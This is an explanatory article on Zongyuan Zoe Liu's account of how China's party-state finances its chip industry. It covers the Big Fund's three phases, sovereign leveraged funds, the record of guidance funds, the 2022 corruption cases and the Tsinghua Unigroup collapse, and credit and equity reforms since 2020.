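# Zongyuan Zoe Liu on state financing of China's semiconductor industry

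## What is the Big Fund, and how does Liu explain state investment funds?

The Big Fund is the common name for the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, through which the Chinese state buys shares in companies that make chips or supply chip factories. It dates from 2014 and has raised about 687 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate) in three phases. The fund becomes a part-owner of a company, rather than giving it money as a subsidy office would, and expects to sell its shares some years later, ideally at a profit.

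Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a senior fellow for China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, studies how China's party-state (the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) turns public money into investment capital of this kind. In *Sovereign Funds*, Liu (2023) told the story of the large funds that invest China's foreign exchange reserves. She testified about them that August at the *Hearing on China's Current Economy* (2023), held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Three years later, in *China's Economic Grand Strategy*, Liu examined how Beijing pays for technology at home.

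Liu does not name the Big Fund in her 2023 written testimony, in that 2026 essay, or in a 2024 interview about the book, so applying her model to the fund is an inference. She comes closest in the interview, CKGSB's *Funding Ambition* (2024), where she said that investing at home had once been a faux pas for sovereign funds and that she now expected them to finance industrial policy in areas such as semiconductors.

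The Big Fund is one of a great many government guidance funds, which are investment funds that Chinese government bodies seed with public money to attract other investors and serve industrial policy. The government chooses the sector, and professional managers raise more capital from state banks, state companies and sometimes private investors. The managers then buy stakes in companies, either directly or through smaller funds. Liu points out that the state absorbs part of the early uncertainty while the managers still pick the companies.

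According to The Wire China's *Mr Yu's Dream Machine* (2026), more than 2,000 local government funds control an estimated RMB 12 trillion, and the Big Fund's three phases are equal to about 6 percent of that sum. An account published by Oxford University Press (2025) describes local governments moving away from companies that borrowed against land and towards guidance funds for science and technology. It uses the Big Fund as a prominent example, although the Big Fund is national. RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* adds that the party-state has a fiscal motive for acting as an investor and coordinator, because doing so spreads the cost of industrial policy across firms and institutions and keeps some of it off the public budget.

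### Where a state without oil finds capital

A sovereign wealth fund normally starts with a surplus. Kuwait set up the first one in 1953 with oil revenue, and Norway's works on the same principle. China owns some of the world's biggest state funds even though it is the largest importer of commodities. In *Zongyuan Zoe Liu on China's Sovereign Funds*, an excerpt from the book, Liu argues that China's funds belong to a different class, which she calls sovereign leveraged funds. Their starting capital comes from the state's willingness to take on financial risk, and the state can do this in two ways.

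Explicit leverage means borrowing. Liu's example is China Investment Corporation (CIC), which Beijing incorporated in September 2007. The finance ministry issued RMB 1.55 trillion of special bonds and used the proceeds to buy $200 billion of foreign reserves from the People's Bank of China, the central bank. It then put those dollars into CIC and remained the fund's sole shareholder. The ministry bought the reserves because Chinese law forbids the central bank to buy government bonds directly or to finance government spending, and a purchase moved the dollars out without changing the law. The state acquired a new pool of risky investments, along with a debt to bondholders that it must pay however CIC's investments perform. Liu told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the operation took little financial engineering and a great deal of political engineering.

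With implicit leverage, the state converts safe assets it already owns into shares in companies that have their own debts, without issuing new bonds. China first did this in 2003, when it moved $66.4 billion of reserves into a vehicle called Central Huijin, which used them to rescue the failing state banks.

This counts as leverage because the company's debt magnifies the state's gains and losses. Suppose the state sells 100 of safe foreign bonds and buys 100 of shares in a company that has also borrowed 300. The company has assets of 400. If those assets lose a quarter of their value, the remaining 300 is owed to the lenders, who have first claim, and the state loses its entire 100. In general, a fractional fall *x* in the company's assets costs its shareholders *x*(1 + D/E) of their stake, up to the whole of it, where D is the company's debt and E its equity. Here the multiplier is four,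 so a 25 percent fall wipes out the stake. The same multiplier applies to gains. Yet the state has issued no debt, and its own balance sheet has not grown, because it has only swapped 100 of bonds for 100 of shares.

Liu holds that explicit and implicit leverage are economically the same and differ only in the accounting and in how much the public notices. She is right about net worth, since a fund that loses 100 leaves the state 100 poorer under either method. They are less alike for a treasury that has to find cash. After a total loss, the ministry still owes interest and principal under explicit leverage but owes nothing further under implicit leverage, because a shareholder is not liable for the company's debts. A fund can also combine the two by starting with borrowed money and then buying shares in indebted companies.

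Her account of the politics does not depend on that equivalence. She argues that officials usually find implicit leverage more convenient because liabilities that stay out of the official accounts are easier to take on. Whichever method they use, agencies will fight over who controls the money. Her research rule is "follow the money, find the politics," so she reads a fund's balance sheet to see which part of the state won control of the money.

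### The playbook

Shares also bring control, which Liu sees as the reason the model spread. Without a ministry issuing an order, a fund can vote against a company's managers, threaten to sell its shares and push down the company's value, or attract other investors, who see a stake as safer when a prestigious state fund also holds one.

In November 2013, a year after Xi Jinping became party leader, the Central Committee called for "state-owned capital investment companies". These state holding companies steer strategic industries as shareholders, whereas ministries once steered them by administrative command. Liu told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that they are in effect sovereign leveraged funds with a mandate for strategic sectors, such as civil aviation, energy and minerals, nuclear power, and shipping and logistics. In July 2014 SASAC, the commission that supervises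 state enterprises, began converting nineteen large groups into such companies, and five had completed the change by June 2022. In 2017 SASAC's own task shifted from administering enterprises to managing capital.

One link to the earlier funds is Lou Jiwei, the founding chairman of CIC. He was finance minister when Beijing worked out the details of the 2013 plan, and he was the main author of the policy document on it. He wanted the new holding companies to form a "separation zone" between government and market. In Liu's view, he was drawing on the organisation of CIC and Central Huijin, which is what she means when she calls these funds a "ready playbook" for Xi's generation of leaders. Central Huijin had stabilised the banks and CIC had expanded into world markets, so the party had two successes to copy. In her account, the state had changed the instrument it used to control the economy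 but was not retreating from it.

### Three phases, and what they bought

The Big Fund dates from the same period. In June 2014 the government issued guidelines for the chip industry. They called for a $150 billion fund supported by central and provincial governments, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to USTR Regarding the 2024 China WTO Compliance Report* (2024). The Big Fund's three phases together still fall well short of that amount. In 2015 Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan set a goal of meeting 70 percent of the country's chip needs with domestic production by 2025.

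| Phase | Year | Capital (RMB billion) | Known investments | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 | Mainly manufacturers, such as SMIC and Yangtze Memory | Selling its holdings |
| II | 2019 | 204.15 | Includes the memory maker Changxin Xinqiao | Investing and selling at once |
| III | 2024 | 344 | Equipment, materials, packaging | Investing |

*China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) gives the same three sums, allowing for rounding. *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure* (The Asia Business Daily) puts phase I at only RMB 98.7 billion. This is almost exactly RMB 40 billion lower, so it probably leaves out one block of the capital.

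The Big Fund's first phase invested mainly in companies that run factories. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, which draws on reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, cites SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and Yangtze Memory, which makes storage chips, as examples. TrendForce also names CXMT, which makes working memory for computers, in its account of investments across the phases. A separate management company, Sino IC Capital, ran the first two phases. Corruption investigations that began in July 2022 brought down several of the fund's executives.

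How long the fund keeps a typical stake is not public, and the dates give only a rough idea. Phase I opened in 2014 and is still selling stakes in 2026, while phase II began selling before it had finished buying. Private venture funds commonly promise their investors that they will close after about ten years, so phase I has been patient by that standard, though not extraordinarily so.

Phase III was established on 24 May 2024 with registered capital of RMB 344 billion, more than the first two phases combined. Fortune (2024) reported that the money came from the central government and from state-owned banks and enterprises, including Industrial & Commercial Bank of China. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder with about 17 percent, and China Development Bank Capital, the investment arm of a state policy bank, holds 10.5 percent, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TrendForce's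 *China's Big Fund Phase Three Commences* (2024) noted that the company registry lists Zhang Xin as Phase III's legal representative.

Registered capital is the amount shareholders have pledged, and in Chinese companies they may pay it in over years. The press reported RMB 60 billion from the finance ministry as "paid-in", but that is 17.4 percent of RMB 344 billion, which is the ministry's entire share. It looks much more like the amount the ministry pledged than cash that had arrived within days of registration. Li, in *China's Big Fund Phase 3*, reported in early 2025 that the phase had launched with RMB 160 billion. That sum probably describes capital assigned to sub-funds, and it does not show how much shareholders had paid in. No published total establishes that amount, and treating RMB 344 billion as money already invested in the chip industry overstates it, perhaps by a lot.

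The first investments were slow and small. TrendForce's *China's "Big Fund III" Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) identified the first publicly disclosed deal, in September 2025, almost sixteen months after phase III was registered. A sub-fund called Guotou Jixin, with RMB 71 billion of capital, 99.9 percent of it from phase III, committed up to RMB 450 million to Piotech Jianke, which makes equipment for bonding chips on top of one another, a step in producing the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. At the announced valuation (RMB 2.5 billion before a new injection of up to RMB 1.04 billion), the money would buy about 13 percent of the company. According to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025), the same sub-fund took 25 percent of Nantong Crystal two months later. Nantong Crystal supplies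 materials for lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. Another sub-fund, Huaxin Dingxin, has bought 18 percent of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which packages several small chips into one working unit. TrendForce reports that equipment and materials have been the most active part of the portfolio.

Reports from 2026 differ on where Phase III's investment is heading. In August TrendForce described a move away from factories and towards packaging, equipment and computing chips. In November DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described a move towards factories for 12-inch wafers (the large silicon discs on which manufacturers make most modern chips) and acquisitions of equipment makers. The known deals fit TrendForce's account better, but they are tiny compared with the fund, and a single large factory can require more money than dozens of stakes like the one in Piotech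 Jianke. Phase III could easily be doing most of its deals in equipment and packaging while putting most of its money into factories. Both accounts include equipment, so Phase III does seem to be investing there. A DIGITIMES headline of March 2026 also reported a Big Fund investment outside the chip industry, of $362 million in the humanoid robot maker Galbot, without giving the phase.

### Who loses if a chipmaker fails

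In 2023 the memory maker Changxin Xinqiao raised about RMB 39 billion from its shareholders. Phase II of the Big Fund supplied RMB 14.6 billion, or 37 percent, and other investors supplied the rest.

Memory factories are expensive, and companies that build them usually borrow as well as raise equity. Assume, for illustration, that Changxin Xinqiao borrowed another RMB 60 billion, spent everything on plant, and then failed. If the plant sold for 80 billion, the lenders would get their 60 billion back and the shareholders would divide the remaining 20 billion. Phase II would receive about 7.5 billion, a loss of 7.1 billion. If the plant sold for 50 billion, about half of what it cost, the lenders would lose 10 billion and the shareholders would lose everything, including phase II's 14.6 billion. This is Liu's implicit leverage in a single company, because the company's debt would magnify the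 state's losses even though the government had not issued a bond or guaranteed a loan.

Phase II is itself a company with shareholders, so the finance ministry and the other state investors behind it would then bear the loss in proportion to their holdings. The loss would not ruin them, since RMB 14.6 billion is 7 percent of phase II's capital and profits on other stakes might cover it.

In China, the lenders who are repaid before shareholders may be state banks. In the CKGSB interview, Liu described Central Huijin as the chief shareholder of more than nineteen state-owned banks, policy banks and insurers. If one of those banks had made the loan, the state would own part of both the company and its creditor. Repaying debt before equity would then affect which public institution took the loss more than whether the public took it.

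### How well the model fits

The Big Fund differs most obviously from Liu's cases in the source of its money. CIC and Central Huijin began with foreign exchange reserves, while the Big Fund's capital came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies. But Liu's definition of implicit leverage is wider than her cases. It can start from any "existing pools of low-risk capital", with reserves as one example. A state bank that gives up safe assets for a share of phase III fits that definition quite well, but a state company that invests its profits fits it badly. If the company's investment also counted as leverage, so would every purchase of shares in a company with debts, and the term would no longer describe anything particular to China.

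Reserves are linked to the Big Fund indirectly, through the institutions Liu studied, which helped build the balance sheets the fund now draws on. Liu testified that China Development Bank received cash injections from CIC, and the bank's investment arm is now phase III's second-largest known shareholder. This does not show that reserves pay for chip factories, because the bank's money comes from many places and nobody can trace a particular injection to a particular stake.

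Phase III's busiest sub-fund has a more direct connection to Liu's work. The "Guotou" in its name is the Chinese short name of the State Development & Investment Corporation (SDIC), and TrendForce has translated the sub-fund's name as SDIC Jixin. In 2023, Liu listed SDIC as one of five groups that had finished converting into state-owned capital investment companies. She did not include chips among her examples of industries, but SDIC has evidently given its name, and presumably managers, to a sub-fund through which the Big Fund buys equipment makers.

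Explicit leverage is harder to find in the Big Fund's third phase, since published accounts of its capital mention shareholders but no bonds issued on the fund's behalf. The national venture capital guidance fund, which began operating in December 2025, is a much closer match to CIC. Liu records that its RMB 100 billion came from ultra-long special Treasury bonds. As with CIC, the state borrowed money and used it as risk capital, but this time without first exchanging it for foreign currency.

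The Big Fund and CIC also differ in who controls them. The finance ministry became CIC's only shareholder after the bargaining of 2007. It holds about 17 percent of the Big Fund's phase III, and the rest belongs to banks and companies that also answer to the state but have their own businesses to protect. Liu expects a contest over any such pool of capital, and the Big Fund has more shareholders who could compete than CIC did.

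## How well has the money been spent, and what did the corruption cases show?

At the New York launch of her book in 2023, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Liu said that the economic performance of China's sovereign funds varied from fund to fund. She said Central Huijin had done well at home, since a large shareholder in China's biggest banks can more or less count on a handsome return. CIC's foreign portfolio had very rarely beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies that anyone can track cheaply, and was "at most mediocre" compared with its international peers. Liu doubted that economic return was the best measure for the investment companies linked to China's foreign exchange agency, such as the Silk Road Fund, which pays for ports and highways abroad.

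She made that allowance for the Silk Road Fund and similar funds, and did not mention chips. Extending it to the Big Fund is reasonable, because the Big Fund also has a policy purpose. But a fund that need not make money must be judged by some other standard, or nothing would count as failure. Guidance funds have two other stated aims, to draw in private investors and to build up an industry. Profit, private investment and industrial development do not always go together. A fund can make a large profit on a company that would have thrived without it, and a chip factory that loses money for years may still be worth having if foreign suppliers stop selling.

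### Targets, idle funds and missing private money

Most figures on guidance funds come from one database, run by the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, combined its totals with hundreds of Chinese-language audits, interviews and press reports, mostly from 2014 to 2020. They counted 1,741 funds in early 2020, which had raised RMB 4.76 trillion of their RMB 11 trillion target, or 43 percent. Wei, Ang and Jia, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, used the database's figures through the end of 2021 and interviewed five people in Beijing who were familiar with the funds. By then China had 1,849 funds. Only 26 percent had reached their target size, and 34 percent had made at least one investment.

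The figures are bad, though probably not as bad as they look. Some 61 percent of the funds were still raising money in 2021, and a young fund that has raised half its target could still reach it. Counting funds also gives a dormant city fund the same weight as the Big Fund, whose first phase raised almost RMB 19 billion more than its RMB 120 billion target.

The share of idle funds is the least reliable number. Zero2IPO can record only deals that have some public record, so a fund that invests quietly looks idle. State auditors examined 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that six had never invested, or one in six, compared with two in three in the database. Wei and colleagues cite this audit and conclude that the real situation is worse than the auditors found. It seems at least as likely that the database missed deals. Although the audit was small and came a few years earlier, the auditors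 could examine the funds' accounts.

Individual cases show the waste more plainly. Luong and colleagues describe a western province with several separate funds for biotech and pharmaceuticals, and a city in central China with nearly ten funds for "strategic emerging industries". Shandong's auditors found that almost RMB 2 billion of guidance money had gone into uses such as entrusted loans and asset management plans, financial products that have little to do with new technology. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects that one sub-fund backed fell short of expectations, and eight were in litigation when the fund withdrew. The lawsuits are harder to explain than the disappointing results, which a venture capitalist might accept because one or two big successes can pay for the rest. Most guidance funds were not taking a venture capitalist's risks anyway, since only about a quarter of their investments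 went to companies at the seed or start-up stage and 31 percent went to mature ones.

Private money was scarce as well. Guidance funds usually plan to raise 70 to 80 percent of their capital from what officials call "social capital", which includes money from state banks and state companies as well as private investors. The National Audit Office looked at 235 funds in 2016 and found that they fell far short of this, though accounts of its finding differ. Wei and colleagues report that private capital supplied 15 percent of the money raised, while the translation that Luong and colleagues give reads more as if only 15 percent of the funds had raised any social capital.

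The Big Fund's first phase did worse on this test than the average guidance fund. A 2018 Chinese commentary, translated by Luong and colleagues, lists its main shareholders as the finance ministry (26 percent), China Development Bank's investment arm (23 percent), the state tobacco company (14 percent), and a Beijing development company and China Mobile (7 percent each). No private investor took part. The fund did find partners at the factory level. An opinion article in the Taipei Times estimates that the fund and its co-investors expanded China's chipmaking capacity by $70 billion between 2014 and 2019, more than three times the first phase's capital. The estimate does not separate private partners from local governments and state companies, so it doesn't show that state money attracted private money.

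The people Wei and colleagues interviewed explained why good private investors keep away. Local governments tell a venture firm to invest in a particular place or industry, and they expect it to bring two or three yuan of private money for each yuan of government money. Leading firms can raise money without such conditions, so the firms that agree tend to be weaker ones that need the government's cash, and these are the least able to raise the private money. Local leaders also move on after a few years. Their successors gain nothing by rescuing an old fund and often start a new one.

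Beijing's 2018 criteria for evaluating funds add to the problem. Half the marks are for policy performance, meaning how much capital a fund has attracted and whether it steers private money to favoured sectors. Financial return counts only once the fund reaches its exit stage. Wei and colleagues object that the criteria neglect whether the industry receiving the money grows, which is the purpose of funding chips.

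### Liu's four weaknesses

Liu reaches a similar diagnosis from a policy perspective in her 2026 essay, which describes four connected weaknesses in China's state-backed venture finance. Government funding was fragmented. Too little private and institutional money could wait long enough for a return. Fund managers had reason to avoid risk because the system did not accept failure. Investors also had too few ways to sell successful stakes and reinvest the proceeds. As a result, she argues, a great deal of money was available in name but did not become sustained finance for young technology companies.

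The fund studies support most of Liu's account. Provincial funds overlapped, a clear example of fragmentation, and the funds raised over RMB 6 trillion less than they announced. Both studies end before the 2025 reforms, so they describe the system that Beijing set out to repair.

Liu's list of problems fits the Big Fund less well. The fund is a single national pool, so it avoids fragmentation at the top, and it has been able to sell shares on the stock market. But it lacked private investors, and the arrests of 2022 gave its managers more reason than most to fear the consequences of a bad investment.

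### Did the Big Fund make money?

Wei and colleagues call the Big Fund one of the most successful guidance funds. They report that its first phase invested RMB 31.3 billion in 19 listed companies and recorded a return of 125 percent between 2014 and 2019. That would be about 17.6 percent a year if the fund had invested all the money at the start. The S&P 500 returned roughly 80 percent over the same period, including dividends, so the listed shares did very well by the standard Liu applies to CIC.

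They were less than a quarter of the fund, though. A gain of 125 percent on RMB 31.3 billion is about 39 billion. If the other RMB 107 billion earned nothing, the fund as a whole would have gained 28 percent in five years, or about 5 percent a year. To match the S&P 500, the rest of the portfolio would have had to gain about 67 percent. This comparison slightly understates the fund's performance, because it invested its money gradually. But the listed companies are a favorable sample, because a company usually has to be doing well to list. The 125 percent was also probably mostly a paper gain, since the first phase was still selling its stakes in 2026. The fund may well have made a decent profit by 2019, but the return on less than a quarter of its money isn't enough to show that it did.

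### The arrests of 2022

In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, announced that it was investigating Lu Jun. Lu had been chief executive of Sino IC Capital, which managed the Big Fund's money, until late 2020. Investigators then took away Ding Wenwu, who had led the fund since its foundation. The South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* reported that the authorities suspected Ding of "serious violations of discipline and laws", a phrase that usually means corruption but does not specify what the person did. The paper's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe* reported that in August the agency used the phrase again for Du Yang and Yang Zhengfan of Sino IC Capital, and that a third manager, Liu Yang, also came under investigation.

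Of these cases, only Lu's has much public detail. The party expelled him in January 2023, and investigators passed his case to prosecutors. Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China's Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023) lists the accusations as taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position at a state company. Cao, writing in the South China Morning Post, adds that Lu had bought and decorated company properties for "personal enjoyment". Neither Lu's case nor Ding's has produced a widely reported verdict. It therefore remains unclear whether anyone paid a bribe to get an investment that should have gone to a better company, which is the most important question for the fund's record.

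### Tsinghua Unigroup

The case that did reach a verdict concerned the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup and its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo. Unigroup began as a company of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhao's investment firm bought into it in 2010. Under Zhao, its assets grew from RMB 1.3 billion in 2009 to RMB 297.8 billion in 2019, according to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025). He bought two Chinese designers of phone chips for RMB 16.2 billion and merged them into Unisoc. He also paid $2.5 billion for 51 percent of the network equipment maker H3C and €2.27 billion for Linxens, a French maker of chip connectors. Unigroup also held Yangtze Memory.

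Zhao paid for this expansion by "borrowing short to invest long". A chip company may need many years to earn back its cost, but Unigroup's debts fell due much sooner, so the group had to keep issuing new bonds to repay the old ones. This works as long as lenders believe that someone stronger would support the borrower. Unigroup's lenders could draw confidence from its link to the university and from signs of official favour. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reports that the head of SASAC, the state-enterprise regulator, visited the group's offices in July 2018, a day after Unigroup announced the Linxens deal.

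That same year the university began to withdraw. From March 2019 Unigroup could not issue new bonds, and in November 2020 it defaulted. Notebookcheck puts its debts at about $31 billion. A court-supervised restructuring began in July 2021 and ended on 11 July 2022, when the old shareholders handed the whole group to a new consortium. The authorities detained Zhao five days later.

Unigroup's financing at most loosely resembles what Liu calls implicit leverage. The group borrowed on the strength of the university's reputation, and the public sector took on a risk that no government account recorded.

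On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province convicted Zhao of embezzlement, of illegally profiting friends and relatives, and of harming a listed company. According to Qin, Zhao let companies under an associate, Li Luyuan, cheaply buy property that Unigroup should have bought, which took more than RMB 470 million from the state. He also handed profitable business to Li and other associates and overpaid Li's companies for managing construction, which cost more than RMB 890 million. Cheap leases to Li's company cost the listed firm another RMB 46 million. The court sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve and confiscated all his property. He will face life in prison unless he commits further crimes during the two years, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

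Caixin (2025) places the case within a crackdown centred on the Big Fund, but the crimes mainly involved a science park in Beijing's Tongzhou district and the buildings around Yangtze Memory's factory, and had little to do with choosing chip investments. The three sums total about RMB 1.4 billion, or half a percent of Unigroup's assets in 2019. Zhao's thefts were enormous for one man, but they could not have sunk the company. It failed because it borrowed too much, which is a common cause of business failure.

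### From corruption to failure

Wuhan Hongxin failed for different reasons. Founded in 2017, it planned to spend RMB 128 billion on advanced chip factories and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, Taiwan's leading contract chipmaker, but it never went into production. A district government in Wuhan owned 10 percent. The private company that owned the rest had no record in chips and, according to the Chinese press, never paid in its share of the capital. The district took Hongxin over in November 2020, and the staff lost their jobs the following year. Whatever the promoters intended, they got as far as they did only because local officials failed to make basic checks. The Big Fund had no stake in the project; provincial governments had "jumped on the bandwagon" with chip ventures of their own. The national fund's losses and the district's need different remedies, though they are easy to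 lump together as "China's chip scandals". Prosecuting a fund manager does not help a district vet chip companies, and better checks in Wuhan would not have stopped Zhao from relying on short-term debt.

Chiang (2022), in *Exposing China's Semiconductor Vulnerabilities*, took the arrests and the turmoil at the fund as a sign of a critical weakness, and pointed out that China still relied on foreign countries for advanced chips after years of heavy investment. TechNode (2022), writing the same week, described the fund as instrumental in developing successful chipmakers such as SMIC and Yangtze Memory.

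Chiang's argument about imports is a serious one, but it doesn't depend on whether the fund's managers were honest. Corruption strengthens it only if the thieves took a large part of the money or if bribes sent the money to the wrong companies. The stolen share was tiny at Unigroup, but nobody outside the investigation knows how large it was at the Big Fund.

TechNode's reply is also flawed, because SMIC was making chips more than a decade before the Big Fund existed, and state backing for a successful company does not prove that the backing caused the success. Yangtze Memory is a better example, because it dates from after the fund's creation and needed vast sums before it could sell anything. It is one of the industry's best results, and it came out of Unigroup, which had the industry's most notorious chairman. The factory outlasted both his chairmanship and the group's bankruptcy. Corruption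 and industrial capability can therefore grow in the same company, and the arrests alone are poor evidence that the Big Fund failed to build anything.

The corruption cases may have done more harm through their effect on the people who came next. The analyst Jordan Schneider thought the investigations would not paralyse the industry but would terrify the fund's next head, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Liu's 2026 essay does not discuss the chip prosecutions, but it describes a financial system that Beijing designed to tolerate commercial failure more and fraud less. Liu treats the two aims as compatible. They are on paper, but a manager who has honestly lost a billion yuan on a bad chip company still has to hope that investigators will not mistake the loss for fraud.

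An executive told Wei and colleagues that local governments like to boast of a fund's target size but then avoid large investments, because under Xi's anti-corruption campaign they fear being accused of losing state assets. The same caution might help explain the slow start of the Big Fund's third phase, although a new fund of that size could also start slowly for routine reasons, such as hiring managers and setting up sub-funds.

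## How does Liu say Beijing has rebuilt technology finance since 2020?

In her 2026 essay, Liu treats caution about risky investments as a weakness of China's whole financial system. Fund managers who fear blame for an honest loss prefer safe companies, and so do banks. Beijing began to rebuild the system in late 2020, after the United States had shown how easily it could cut Chinese companies off from American technology.

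In April 2018 the US Commerce Department issued a denial order barring American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2019 the department put ZTE's larger rival Huawei on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. A year later it expanded the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that factories in other countries make with American technology. ZTE and Huawei were highly successful exporters, but Liu stresses that this did not protect them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing's planners had worried mainly about economic shocks from abroad, but now they came to see dependence itself as a danger.

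Liu thinks Beijing prioritizes technologies that matter for productivity or security and that a foreign government could withhold, rather than seeking to make everything at home. Her list of these "chokeholds" includes advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

China's banks were badly suited to paying for this. A bank earns only interest if a borrower succeeds but can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails, so it looks for collateral, past profits and steady cash flow. A young chip design company may have none of these. In April 2022 a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping concluded that the financial system as a whole was poorly suited to financing innovation, which is slow and risky. In 2023 the party set up a central commission for finance and another for science and technology, and placed both above the ministries.

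### Control without ownership

In Liu's account, the party chooses the fields, while banks and fund managers choose the companies, and the state takes on part of the losses. She calls the aim "control without ownership". The state decides which companies qualify for cheap money, whose losses it will share and who may list on the stock market, without needing to hold shares in them. A private company that wants these advantages has good reason to work on what the party wants.

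This differs from the method in Liu's book, in which the state steered companies by becoming their shareholder. It also gives the state less control, because a large shareholder can remove a chief executive, while a company that leaves the ministries' list loses only its access to cheaper finance. The state's power over a company with plenty of customers and cash would be better described as influence.

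Other analysts give much the same account. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘Command Innovation’ Model Builds Momentum* describes a campaign since 2018 to tie China's capital markets to party priorities, and RAND sorts Xi-era industrial policy into five channels and 18 instruments.

### Cheaper loans

In April 2022 the central bank created a relending facility, which cheaply refinances part of banks' loans to eligible borrowers. It initially offered RMB 200 billion to 21 banks. Two ministries supplied lists of eligible companies, but a bank could reject any company on them. After making a loan, a bank could refinance 60 percent of the principal at 1.75 percent for a year and renew twice.

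Liu compares this with the 2.85 percent that the central bank then charged on its ordinary one-year loans to banks. If a bank paid that rate on the remaining 40 percent, its funding cost was

0.60 × 1.75% + 0.40 × 2.85% = 1.05% + 1.14% = 2.19%.

The bank saved 0.66 percentage points, or RMB 660,000 a year on a loan of RMB 100 million. Liu notes that this was about a third of the average margin between what Chinese banks earned on their assets and what they paid for funds. A bank with cheap deposits would save less, because the money being replaced cost it less than 2.85 percent.

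The bank still bears the entire default risk, so the saving can justify a riskier loan only if it covers the extra expected losses. Suppose the bank recovers 40 percent of a loan when a borrower fails. It then loses 60 on every 100 it lent, so a saving of 0.66 covers a rise in the annual failure rate of 1.1 percentage points (0.66 divided by 60). That might persuade the bank to lend to a solid company that is slightly too risky, but it would do very little for a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of failing each year. Liu concedes that cheaper funding can't supply collateral or make failure less likely.

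A companion scheme in September 2022 subsidized loans to buyers of new equipment. The central bank refinanced the loans in full, banks could charge at most 3.2 percent, and the finance ministry paid 2.5 percentage points of that, so borrowers paid 0.7 percent or less. Liu considers this relevant to self-reliance because a new domestic technology needs customers as well as inventors.

A combined facility replaced both schemes in April 2024, and its quota had grown to RMB 1.2 trillion by January 2026. At 60 percent refinancing, that could support RMB 2 trillion of loans. But Liu warns that quotas are ceilings. At the end of 2023, the first technology scheme had an outstanding balance of RMB 255.6 billion, while its quota had reached RMB 400 billion. By April 2026, banks had lent RMB 1.5 trillion under the combined facility, but only RMB 218.8 billion (less than 15 percent) counted as technology-innovation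 loans. The facility mostly supports equipment modernisation, so it might well benefit factories in almost any industry, including chip factories buying Chinese machines.

### Shareholders who can wait

Companies too risky for bank loans need equity investors. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government investment funds to stop duplicating one another, adopt clearer mandates and hire professional managers, which responds fairly directly to the complaints about fragmented local funds. The RMB 100 billion national venture capital guidance fund followed that December.

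The new fund usually invests through other funds rather than picking companies itself. According to Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, it put money into three regional funds of roughly RMB 30 billion to 47 billion each, which finance smaller funds that private venture firms typically run. The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other fields. Beijing hopes the national fund will attract RMB 1 trillion from regional governments and private investors, or ten yuan for each yuan of its own, but local governments have struggled to raise two or three yuan for each of theirs.

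Liu argues that this arrangement lets the party-state direct venture capital without owning the funds or the companies. The claim about direction is convincing, but the one about ownership is hard to reconcile with where the money comes from. Wang reports that state capital supplied 82 percent of new contributions from investors in Chinese venture funds in 2024. Whoever supplies most of a fund's capital owns most of its gains and losses, even if a private firm manages the fund.

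The state's share is so high partly because other investors left. The foreign-backed share of Chinese venture deals, by value, fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Wang blames both tension with the United States and Beijing's own policies. New asset management rules in 2018 cut off the largest source of private domestic funding, and a crackdown on internet companies in 2021 closed off many of the ways investors got their money back.

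Wang's interviews in China also cast doubt on how patient this money is. Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they leave. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of those cases the founder is personally liable. This makes the investment much more like a loan and shifts the risk back to the founder, who is least able to bear it. The 2025 reforms are too recent to judge, but the national fund passes its money down the same kind of chain.

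Patient investors must still be able to sell eventually, and the state decides which risky companies' shares the public may buy. In April 2024 Beijing tightened its requirements for companies wanting to list, and two months later it told regulators to give companies with important breakthroughs priority on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology. In June 2025 the regulators again let technology companies that had not yet made a profit list there. They had already allowed listed companies to use their own shares to buy unprofitable ones, which gives early investors another way to exit.

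Beijing has had less success with bonds. At the end of 2024, state-owned companies accounted for nearly 94 percent of outstanding technology-innovation bonds because investors trusted the state behind them more than any private company's technology. From May 2025 regulators invited private technology companies and venture funds to issue these bonds, and in 2026 they encouraged rating agencies to give more weight to research and technology. Liu warns that optimism about a company's future may hide a weak ability to repay.

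### Sharing the losses

In July 2024, four agencies introduced a guarantee for loans to small and medium-sized technology companies. The public guarantee system can bear up to 80 percent of the credit risk, and the bank must keep at least 20 percent so that it has a reason to turn down borrowers who are unlikely to repay.

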